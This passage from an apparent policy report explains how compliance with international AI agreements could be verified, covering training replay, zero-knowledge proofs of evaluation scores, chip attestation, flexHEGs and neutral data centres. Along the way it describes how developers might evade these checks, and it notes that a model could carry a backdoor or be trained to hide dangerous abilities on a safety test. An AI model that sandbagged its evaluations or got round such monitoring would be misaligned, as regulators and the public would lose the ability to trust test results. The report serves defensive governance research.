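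They also found a way to test every segment of a run that uses little compute. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint shows no advantage on the data supposedly processed just before it, the developer probably invented the checkpoint. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, excluding any replay.

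Choi and colleagues tried their methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of other small models. The methods could detect a transcript that joined two different runs or filled a gap with artificial checkpoints. The memorisation test could not detect secret additions to the data, because the verifier did not know which text to test. Replay could detect such additions, since adding 5% of undeclared computer code to one segment moved the weights far enough to expose it.

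A verifier who replays only some segments would miss a modest addition to a few of the others, so the method cannot rule out a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run and the developer cannot hash that data in advance. This gap matters more now that companies such as OpenAI carry out very large reinforcement learning runs.

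Proof-of-training-data also doesn't solve the assurance dilemma by itself. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data, code and weights and will keep them safe. They suggest running the checks on a trusted cluster like Shavit's, but leave that to later work.

They describe their checks as a first proposal that new attacks might break. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial replay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places cryptographic proof-of-training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviews.

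### Why a replay may not match exactly

An honest developer can also fail a replay, because two runs of the same program on the same data may give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

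AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the type of chip or the timing of the work, which can slightly change the total. Each training step builds on the one before, so these small differences grow. The hashes then differ too, so a verifier cannot use them to tell whether the replay came close.

Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the order of operations and using the same hardware and software for the replay. The results then match bit for bit, and the verifier can compare hashes. But fixing the order can slow training, and some operations have no fixed-order version on some chips. A trusted cluster would also need the same chips as the developer, and Shavit suggests each chip type may need its own cluster.

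*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that lets the auditor use a different type of chip from the developer's. The developer trains at higher numerical precision than it needs and records how it rounded the results, so that the auditor can round them the same way. The extra precision slows training, and the rounding records take up storage. The auditor also needs the weights, so the developer must trust the auditor with them.

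The usual alternative is to accept a replay that comes close enough. *OVIG* (2026) describes one such scheme. A customer publishes the training task and the permitted difference, the company doing the training commits to its record, and a committee replays random intervals. The company is paid only if every interval passes. A wider permitted difference fails fewer honest developers but gives dishonest ones more room to make small changes.

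### AFTUNE's results

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a working system that combines commitments, sampling and replay. It is designed for a client that pays a cloud company (the prover) to fine-tune a model on the client's data. The company keeps the model's weights secret, but the client wants to know that it received all the training it paid for and that nobody tampered with the model.

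A model passes data through a stack of layers. AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps. The cloud company saves only the boundary states, the numbers that enter and leave each block plus the weights at its start and end. It sends their hashes to the client during the run.

Afterwards, the client chooses some blocks to check. A protected area of the cloud company's processor, which relies on confidential computing, checks each block's hashes, recomputes the block and reports whether the results agree within a tolerance. It handles one block at a time, so the whole model never has to fit in the protected memory.

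If the cloud company hashes false numbers, they will conflict with a recomputation somewhere, because the output of each block is the input of the next. The chain begins with the client's own data and a hash of the original model that the cloud company published before the contract. The client learns only whether the blocks passed, and the weights stay private. Both sides have to trust the protected area of the processor, since Jin and colleagues do not consider attacks on it.

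For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, AFTUNE made fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower. Bigger blocks reduced the slowdown but took longer to check, up to about two minutes each. Every 2,048 training examples also required at least 179 gigabytes of storage. At that rate, two million examples would fill about 175 terabytes. These tests used a simple method of updating the weights. With AdamW, which language model developers commonly use, the slowdown for a model with 8 billion weights rose from 21% to 33%.

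Jin and colleagues also calculated how likely a client would be to catch various violations in that smaller model:

| Violation | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
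| Altering 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipping half the training steps affects half the blocks, so a client that checks seven blocks is almost certain to find an affected one. Someone who alters weights can confine the change to a single block, and a client that checks half the blocks then has only an even chance of finding it. The client is much more likely to find a violation if it knows where the violation must appear, as with replaced data, but to know where to look it has to guess what kind of violation to expect.

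Jin and colleagues also tested whether someone could hide cheating within the tolerance. During fine-tuning, the harmful changes they tried were far larger than the rounding differences. But during inference with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding differences were sometimes as large as the change needed to alter the model's answer. A 32-bit format made the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and Jin and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for checking inference.

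AFTUNE shows that replay can work on real models without revealing the weights. But Jin and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and inference, on models with at most 14 billion weights, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips. AFTUNE also depends on a client who supplies the data and can hash it independently. Under an AI agreement, a developer training its own model would choose the data, so a verifier would have to establish separately what it contains.

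### What a valid log leaves open

Sealed logs cover only the chips that record them. Shavit would exempt some chips from recording snapshots, because firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and because small laboratories might find the rules too expensive. By 2023, chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. A developer could use exempt or older chips for a forbidden run while the logs from its monitored chips all remained accurate.

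In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose combining replay with an account of each data centre's chip time, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. They warn that smaller sites may need such accounts too, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. They also call the shared infrastructure for replay "a tall order". Even a complete account would not cover what happens after the training run. Shavit acknowledges that someone could later copy the weights and use the model on ordinary graphics cards.

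A log can also be complete and accurate even if the model it describes is dangerous. A verifier might confirm that a run stayed below a compute limit, but Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. Testing the finished model on the trusted cluster would help, but Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is at an early stage.

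## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models

To test a model on Shavit's trusted cluster, the developer has to load the weights onto a machine it does not fully control. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep the weights on its own computers, run the test itself, and send the verifier a file that proves the result.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are identical apart from their colour. Her friend Ben is colour-blind and suspects they are the same colour. Ben takes one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and either swaps the balls or doesn't. He then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

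The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Anna can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the prover almost certainly fails. Anna would soon guess wrong.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns only that the claim is true. Ben already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so Anna's answers don't tell him which one is red.

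Ben's random swaps serve the same purpose as the coin tosses in the warhead scheme. In proofs about computer programs, a hash of the prover's earlier messages can replace the verifier's random choices. The prover can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

### How a developer proves what its model did

The developer first commits to the weights in a way that lets it later prove facts about them while keeping them hidden. It then rewrites the model's calculation as equations. For example, if part of a model multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by secret weights *a* and *b* and adds the results to get *y*, the equation is 4*a* + 5*b* = *y*. Some steps, such as exponentials, are awkward to write this way. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the two sides handle these steps with an agreed table of inputs and outputs. The developer proves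 that every pair it used is in the table.

Next, the developer proves that all the equations hold. Showing them to the verifier one by one would reveal the weights, so many systems instead use sumcheck, which takes a claim about a large sum and halves the number of terms in each round. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the developer sends a short formula, and the verifier tests it at a random number. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two of the slightly more complicated formulas in sumcheck can agree at only a few points, so a false formula would almost never match the true one at a number picked from billions. After the last round, the developer proves that the one remaining value agrees with its commitment. The developer masks the messages with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

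The verifier usually needs between a few milliseconds and a few seconds to check the finished proof.

These equations use whole numbers, while AI models normally use decimals. The developer therefore has to convert the model, and the proof covers only the converted version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original 86.3% of the time. Either the company would have to offer its customers the converted model, or the verifier would have to accept test results from a close copy. However, whole numbers avoid the rounding differences that can make an honest developer fail a replay.

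### Proving that a model scored below a limit

Suppose an agreement bans any model that can answer more than 40 out of 200 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a protocol that suits such a claim:

1. The two sides agree on the model's architecture, the scoring rule and the limit.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
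3. The verifier chooses the 200 questions and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model, which scores 31, and proves that the committed weights produce this score on these questions.
5. The verifier checks the proof and confirms that 31 is within the limit.

If the developer saw the questions before committing, it could train the model to fail them. Liang and colleagues estimate that forging a proof after committing would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts.

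The verifier learns the score in this protocol, but an extra equation could hide it. The developer would prove only that 40 minus the score is between 0 and 63. A score of 45 would give −5, so the proof would fail.

The proof hides the weights, the training data and the intermediate values the model computes as it answers. It reveals the claim, the questions and the architecture, including the model's size. Some developers would object to revealing the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from the METR evaluators in its offices. The developer also sees the questions, so the verifier needs new ones for the next model.

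Neither side has to trust the other's hardware, but both have to trust the cryptography and the software, and check that the equations describe the agreed test. The software may be the weaker point. According to Solberg, Anthropic's proof system FlashProve has a computer-checked mathematical proof that its protocol is secure, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that implement it.

### What proofs cost

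Proving that a model ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. Chipmakers design AI chips for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model used about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The job fit on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

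Inference proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights. In 2026, Solberg's system Sable proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would together leak a model's secret weights. He intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

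FlashProve hides the model's weights. It can prove runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. With one H100 and about 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory, it processes 111 tokens a second. Most of these are tokens the model reads, because by default each proof covers 1,024 tokens and certifies only the token that follows them. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

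Other designs try to make proving even more efficient. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work at once. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) checks a sample of the model's matrix multiplications while keeping the weights hidden.

Training is harder to prove because each step also updates the weights. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with only 10 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reduces the work by proving a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step this way is still about 1,000 times as much work as running it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step and up to 38 gigabytes of memory, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model being trained.

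| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | A run of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | The next token after 1,024 tokens | 400 billion | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Yes |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 882 seconds | Yes |

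The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. If proving a full training run also took 1,000 times as much computation as the run itself, proving a one-month run on 10,000 chips would take the same chips another 83 years.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving only how the finished model performs. They estimate that a 512-token test on a model with 13 billion weights would take 131 seconds, after a one-time commitment to the weights that would take about half an hour. At that rate, 200 separate questions would take a little over seven hours. They reached the estimate by adding up timings of individual operations on artificial data, so it is less reliable than a timed audit of a real model would be.

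FlashProve is well suited to multiple-choice tests because each answer needs only one token. At its reported speed, proving the answers to 200 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour, although the verifier would see each answer, not just the total score. Proving test results is therefore already practical for some large models, but full training is still far too much to prove.

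### Opening a sample of the computation

A verifier that can accept less certainty and privacy can use a method that needs much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposed checking only a small part of each run. The developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate number the model computes. The verifier then picks one output at random and follows a random path back through the layers to the input. At each layer, the developer reveals one number on the path, the numbers that fed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier repeats the calculation of that number and checks everything revealed against the commitments.

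For Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate numbers took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM, a full zero-knowledge system from 2024, took 388 seconds to produce a proof. Checking time also fell from 2.4 seconds to 12 milliseconds, but the proof grew from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes.

The method is best at catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, because models that give different answers also differ at many points in their internal calculations. In tests with 25 pieces of text, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differed measurably along the sampled paths. A company that runs the right model but alters a single number is much harder to catch. If that number is one of 4,096 in a layer, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it, and the verifier would need about 9,400 paths to have a 90% chance. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of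 forging the intermediate numbers. All three failed, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks may exist.

The method also reveals some of the real weights in every proof. The European Commission might accept that, since it can already demand a model's weights, but a developer would not want to send them to a rival state. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of the sampled path, which should take much less computation than proving the whole run, but they leave this to future work.

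### Claims that need an outside judgement

A multiple-choice test has an answer key, so the developer can include the scoring in its equations. But deciding whether a model's written advice would help someone make a weapon may require an expert or a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (October 2026) showed in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such claims are harder to prove privately. They call the outside source of judgement an oracle. The prover and the verifier can both ask it questions, but neither can calculate its answers.

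Researchers have proved that no method can verify every claim of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the verifier may take much longer than the original computation. One of their examples is a company that claims to have designed a drug that passes certain laboratory tests but wants to keep the molecule secret. To repeat the tests, a business partner would need a sample, and could analyse it to discover the molecule's structure.

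The mathematical argument uses a large table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and a zero means the molecule passes the test. The company claims to know a row that contains only zeros. If the table has 20 columns and about a million rows, there is a 37% chance that no such row exists.

A dishonest company could pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros and otherwise follow the honest procedure. A verifier that never looks at that row receives the same messages as it would if the claim were true. To detect the lie, the verifier has to know which row to look at, but the row's identity is secret.

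The proof assumes that the oracle's answers are random and unrelated to one another. Laboratory results and expert opinions usually follow patterns, so a private proof may still be possible for a particular test. Chiesa and colleagues also show that debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has the same problem.

The proposed solution is for the oracle to sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For example, an expert could grade a model's answers about dangerous viruses and sign each answer together with its grade. The developer could then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a full set of signed grades and that the expert found no more than 2% of the answers useful. The verifier would see neither the answers nor the individual grades. The method works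 for any such claim, and its only cryptographic assumption is a secure hash function.

The expert still sees the answers, so the developer has to trust the expert to keep them secret. The verifier has to trust the expert to grade honestly and to protect the key. Two rival governments would have to agree on which person or laboratory to use as the expert. They would also need a rule against having the same answer graded twice, because the expert might grade it differently on another day and the developer could keep the better grade.

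### What a correct proof cannot show

A proof covers only the weights behind the commitment. A developer could prove that a weak model passed the test and then sell a stronger one. To prevent this, the verifier could require proofs that customers' answers come from the tested model. It could pick one answer in 1,000 to check after the developer had sent them all. At Sable's cost, these proofs would add only about 5% to the computing bill, though proofs that also hide the weights might cost more. This would work only for answers that the verifier knows about. The developer could still fine-tune a copy of the model for its own use, or train another one on undeclared compute.

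A proof also cannot show that the test measures the right thing. If a developer trained its model to hide its knowledge of biology, the model might score 31 out of 200, and the proof of that score would still be correct. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a proof of one result as a guarantee that a model is safe. An evaluator looking for hidden abilities may want to try many different experiments, and each would need its own equations and proof. Such open-ended testing would be easier at a secured site, but both sides would have to trust the site's hardware.

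## Chips that enforce agreed rules

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which hides data from a machine's operator and lets an outsider check what code the machine is running without taking control of it. Chipmakers developed it for customers who rent computers and do not want the owner to read their data. A verifier could use the same features to check a developer's declared work. Some researchers want to add hardware that would also block computations an agreement forbids.

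### How a chip attests to its code

A chip with confidential computing encrypts a program's memory with keys the machine's operator never has. It also hashes the software as it loads and puts the hash in a signed report. The verifier checks the signature and compares the reported hash with the hash of the program both sides agreed on.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection from a server's main processor to its AI chips. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the AI chips, and an AI chip releases its session keys only after the signed reports pass the check.

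A developer and an evaluator could use this to test a secret model on secret questions. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and the agreed program outputs only the score. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that researchers have already built a prototype. This kind of test takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

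Relying on a chip's reports means trusting the companies that make the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines confidential computing on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture, and certificates link the signature on a report back to the company. The verifier has to trust Nvidia to guard its signing keys and not to certify a false device. It also has to trust Intel or AMD, because Nvidia's system relies on a protected area in the main processor. Most of Nvidia's design is secret, and Gu and colleagues had to infer much of it from the traffic between the software and the chip.

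Another problem between rival states is that the prover keeps the machines in its own building. Gu and colleagues list many flaws that researchers have found in the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and the makers have to keep issuing fixes. Nvidia's protection also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's packaging to read its internal connections. These attacks are difficult and often ruin the chip, but a government could accept ruining many chips to extract one key. Newer hardware removes some weaknesses. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its memory and its direct links to other chips unencrypted, while the next generation encrypts both.

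In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) conclude that attestation may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. If a state might try to defeat it, they would add tamper-evident seals, other sensors and intelligence work. Like Shavit's sealed logs, attestation covers only the chips on which the owner uses it.

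### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would make the checks harder to avoid. The idea came from David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned three reports to develop it. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip.

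Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path into the AI chip, a design they call an interlock. The processor could then block a forbidden computation by withholding the data it needs. It could also encrypt everything that leaves the chip so that only approved chips could read it. They estimate that encrypting the data on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's own. To check that the AI chip does the work its owner declares, the guarantee processor would recalculate a random part of the results, a form of replay on a very small scale.

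The enclosure might have a mesh of fine wires in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which triggers sensors that have a battery in case someone disconnects the power. The system then erases the secret keys so nobody can use the chip to sign false reports. It could also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on its purpose. If the chips only report what they have done, inspectors just need to be able to see that someone has tampered with one. If the chips enforce a rule, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

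Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices in this way for decades. Four devices on sale in 2025 had the highest rating under the main American standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. AI chips are also harder to seal, because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the enclosure.

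Ansari argues that treaty hardware should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence, and does not need to be tamper-proof. That goal is more realistic, but the prover would have to let inspectors visit the chips regularly.

### From a signed rule to a blocked training run

Suppose five governments agree that no training run may go beyond 10²⁶ operations until the model passes a safety test. They also agree that any change to the rules needs four signatures. FlexHEGs could enforce the rule as follows:

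1. The governments write the limit, the test and the pass mark into software, and experts from all five examine the code.
2. Each government that approves signs a hash of the software with its own secret key. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures from different governments on its list, and accepts the software only if there are at least four.
3. Chip owners have to install it, because a chip stops working without a new licence every three months, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use.
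4. When a training run starts, every guarantee processor sets its count of operations to zero. Whenever its chip sends data to another, it attaches a log of the operations that went into the data.
5. When the total reaches 10²⁶, the guarantee processors block further training.
6. The chips run the agreed test on the model. If the model passes, the guarantee processors sign the result and allow training to continue. If it fails, the block remains.

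The log has to list each chip's work separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the log kept only a running total, the first chip would add its own 2,000 again and reach 5,000, although the true number is 3,000.

The verifier receives a signed statement that the chips followed the rule. The weights, the data and the exact number of operations stay private.

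A developer might try to get around the limit by saving an unfinished model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose delaying large amounts of incoming data by three months unless an auditor has approved it. To reach 10²⁷ operations, a developer would need ten runs in a row, and the waits between them would add more than two years. A developer could also train several smaller models and combine them. Petrie and colleagues expect such a combination to perform worse than one large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to allow for it.

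The safety test is harder to secure. A developer could train its model to hide dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call detecting this a very difficult open problem. The guarantee processor also cannot detect how people use a model's answers. If a model finds a flaw in a computer system, the computation looks the same whether the user plans to repair the flaw or exploit it.

### Location checks, licences and cluster limits

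Chips could enforce simpler rules without anyone inspecting what they compute. A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's answer reaches a server in Singapore within four milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. The check reveals only a rough location, and the chip can delay its answer to make it less precise. But if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip, another device could answer in its place.

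Under offline licensing, a chip works for a set time or a set number of operations, and its owner then needs a new licence signed by a regulator. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. The regulator learns which chips need licences but not what they compute. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip each count down a usage allowance. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

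Licences would also help with what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. A government might hide chips in a secret data centre and tell inspectors that it had lost them. If nobody renewed the licences, the chips would stop working wherever they were.

A cluster limit allows a chip to exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others. Large training runs need thousands of chips in constant contact, so chips in small groups are much more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. The verifier learns the size of each group and the speed of its outside connections. The limit would be less effective if developers found better ways to train models over slow connections, a threat that Ansari also raises.

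*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences and cluster limits alongside flexHEGs, because they could reduce risks sooner.

| Mechanism | What the verifier learns | What both sides must trust | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's identity key and the server | What the chip computes, and for whom |
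| Offline licence | Which chips have permission to run | The chip's counter and the issuer | What the chip computes |
| Cluster limit | How many chips can work closely together | The limits on the chips' connections | Whether separate groups cooperate slowly |
| Attestation | Which program ran, and its agreed output | The chipmakers and the site's physical security | What happens on other chips |
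| FlexHEG | Whether a computation obeyed the rules | The design, factory, enclosure and signers of updates | Whether the rules prevent harm, and what happens on other chips |

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to becoming law than the other mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

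Earlier texts differed on how quickly to act. In August 2025 the House Rules Committee (2025) received an amendment that, within a year of becoming law, would have required location verification before chips could be exported. Huizenga (2026), a Republican sponsor of the bill, submitted a version in June 2026 that would first have the government assess possible mechanisms.

A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed it, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

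In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. This was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

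Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But in the same week, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

The bill would do little to help two rivals trust each other, because Washington would learn where exported chips were but Beijing would learn nothing about chips in the United States. A chip can also pass a location check while someone in another country uses it. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

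### Whether a rival could trust the hardware

Fully checking that a finished leading-edge chip matches its design destroys the chip, so a government cannot fully check the chips it will rely on. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should depend on new mechanisms inside chips, and put more hope in monitoring devices outside them.

The designers of flexHEGs reply that the parties could publish the guarantee processor's design, pick finished chips at random and scan them for differences from that design. The guarantee processor would be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip. With an interlock, inspectors would not need to understand the AI chip, whose design could remain a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree, so that a saboteur would have to compromise two supply chains.

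These measures would make it harder to hide a flaw in every chip, but they are weaker against a few altered chips, which a random sample would probably miss. The parties would also have to watch the factories and guard the chips until installation. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first versions would not deserve full trust, and expect governments to combine them with physical inspections, whistleblowers and espionage. Harack and colleagues' caution seems justified for an agreement in the next few years, because governments would need time to review the designs and try to break the hardware.

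Replacing the chips already in use would take longer still. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the system to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers had started in spring 2025, the change would be complete between about 2029 and 2033. Ansari cites a similar estimate of up to four years for development and four for deployment.

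To save time, Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying the network card, the part that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. A project costing $10 million to $100 million might have such a system in use within two to four years if the system fitted easily into existing machines. But a network card is easier to separate from the AI chip than a processor built into the chip would be, and data centre owners would have to cooperate. A government that can make its own chips could also leave the system out of new ones, although others would have some time to notice and respond.

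### Who controls the updates

Rules for AI have to change as the technology does, so somebody needs the power to update the chips. Whoever has that power could also shut down another country's computers, either through an update or by refusing a licence. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the self-disablement system separate from the guarantee processor. Nobody could then trigger self-disablement remotely, so it would not add to this danger.

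Shared control reduces the risk of abuse. If an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, no group smaller than *k* can impose one, but any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it. For example, if four of five governments must sign, any two can block an update. If the chips also need regular licences from the same group, those two can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

An agreement between only two rivals makes the choice harder. Either side can rewrite the rules alone if one signature is enough, but requiring both signatures lets either side block a correction that the other urgently needs. Each government could instead license the chips on its own territory. This would protect it from a foreign shutdown but would also let it license its own violations.

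Petrie and colleagues suggest permanent baseline rules that would let chips keep doing limited work, such as running in small groups, after a licence expired. This would make a shutdown less damaging. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in rules meant to be permanent.

The parties could also drop automatic enforcement and have the chips only report whether they followed the rules. No government would gain the power to switch off another's computers, but each would have to respond to violations by other means. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable, because if one side broke it, the other could stop complying at once. If the chips enforced the rules, a country that secretly found a way around them could get ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. It could also refuse to sign any update that would unlock the rival's chips or fix the flaw.

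They support this with a simple model in which a country values winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and has a 75% chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. Suppose the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that both catastrophe and defeat count as zero. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. The country would therefore be almost indifferent, and a slightly lower chance of winning would deter it. As in Gan's model, nobody knows how real governments would value these outcomes.

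Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments as a middle option between reporting and shared enforcement. A country would lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and the chips would give other countries proof of this. No foreign government would hold a key to them. Two countries could take turns committing a small share of their chips at a time, so that neither had to commit all of its chips first.

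## Network taps and a jointly secured evaluation site

Monitoring equipment outside the AI chips could be ready much sooner than new chips. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install it in as little as several months of focused effort. The equipment does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so engineers from rival states could make it together in an older factory, or test finished devices without destroying them. It would commit to the traffic entering and leaving the AI chips, and a jointly secured site would later check some of that traffic.

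### A neutral data centre

In Harack and colleagues' plan, networking equipment in the prover's data centre hashes everything that passes through it. The prover later sends the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together, and the verifier sends its tests there. The neutral data centre confirms that the data matches the earlier hashes, runs the tests and releases only the result. In another version, the confidential computing features of existing chips produce the hashes. Both versions could run together, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

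The prover could go further and keep each new model encrypted until it passes evaluation. As the model leaves the chips that trained it, the equipment encrypts it with two keys, one from each side, so neither side can read it before it reaches the neutral data centre. If the model passes, the verifier gives the prover its key so that the prover can start using its own copy. The verifier never receives the prover's key. A prover that has spent heavily on a training run would then want to resolve any doubts quickly. But a verifier could also withhold its key for a model that broke no rules, so the agreement would need a deadline for releasing it.

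Both sides would have to trust the neutral data centre with the prover's most valuable files, and trust inspectors to find any cable that bypasses the monitoring equipment. Nobody has built such a data centre. Harack and colleagues list a plan for building one as future research, and say that the difficulty, cost and speed of installing the network equipment on a large scale are unknown.

They rate six kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

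| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates possible misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
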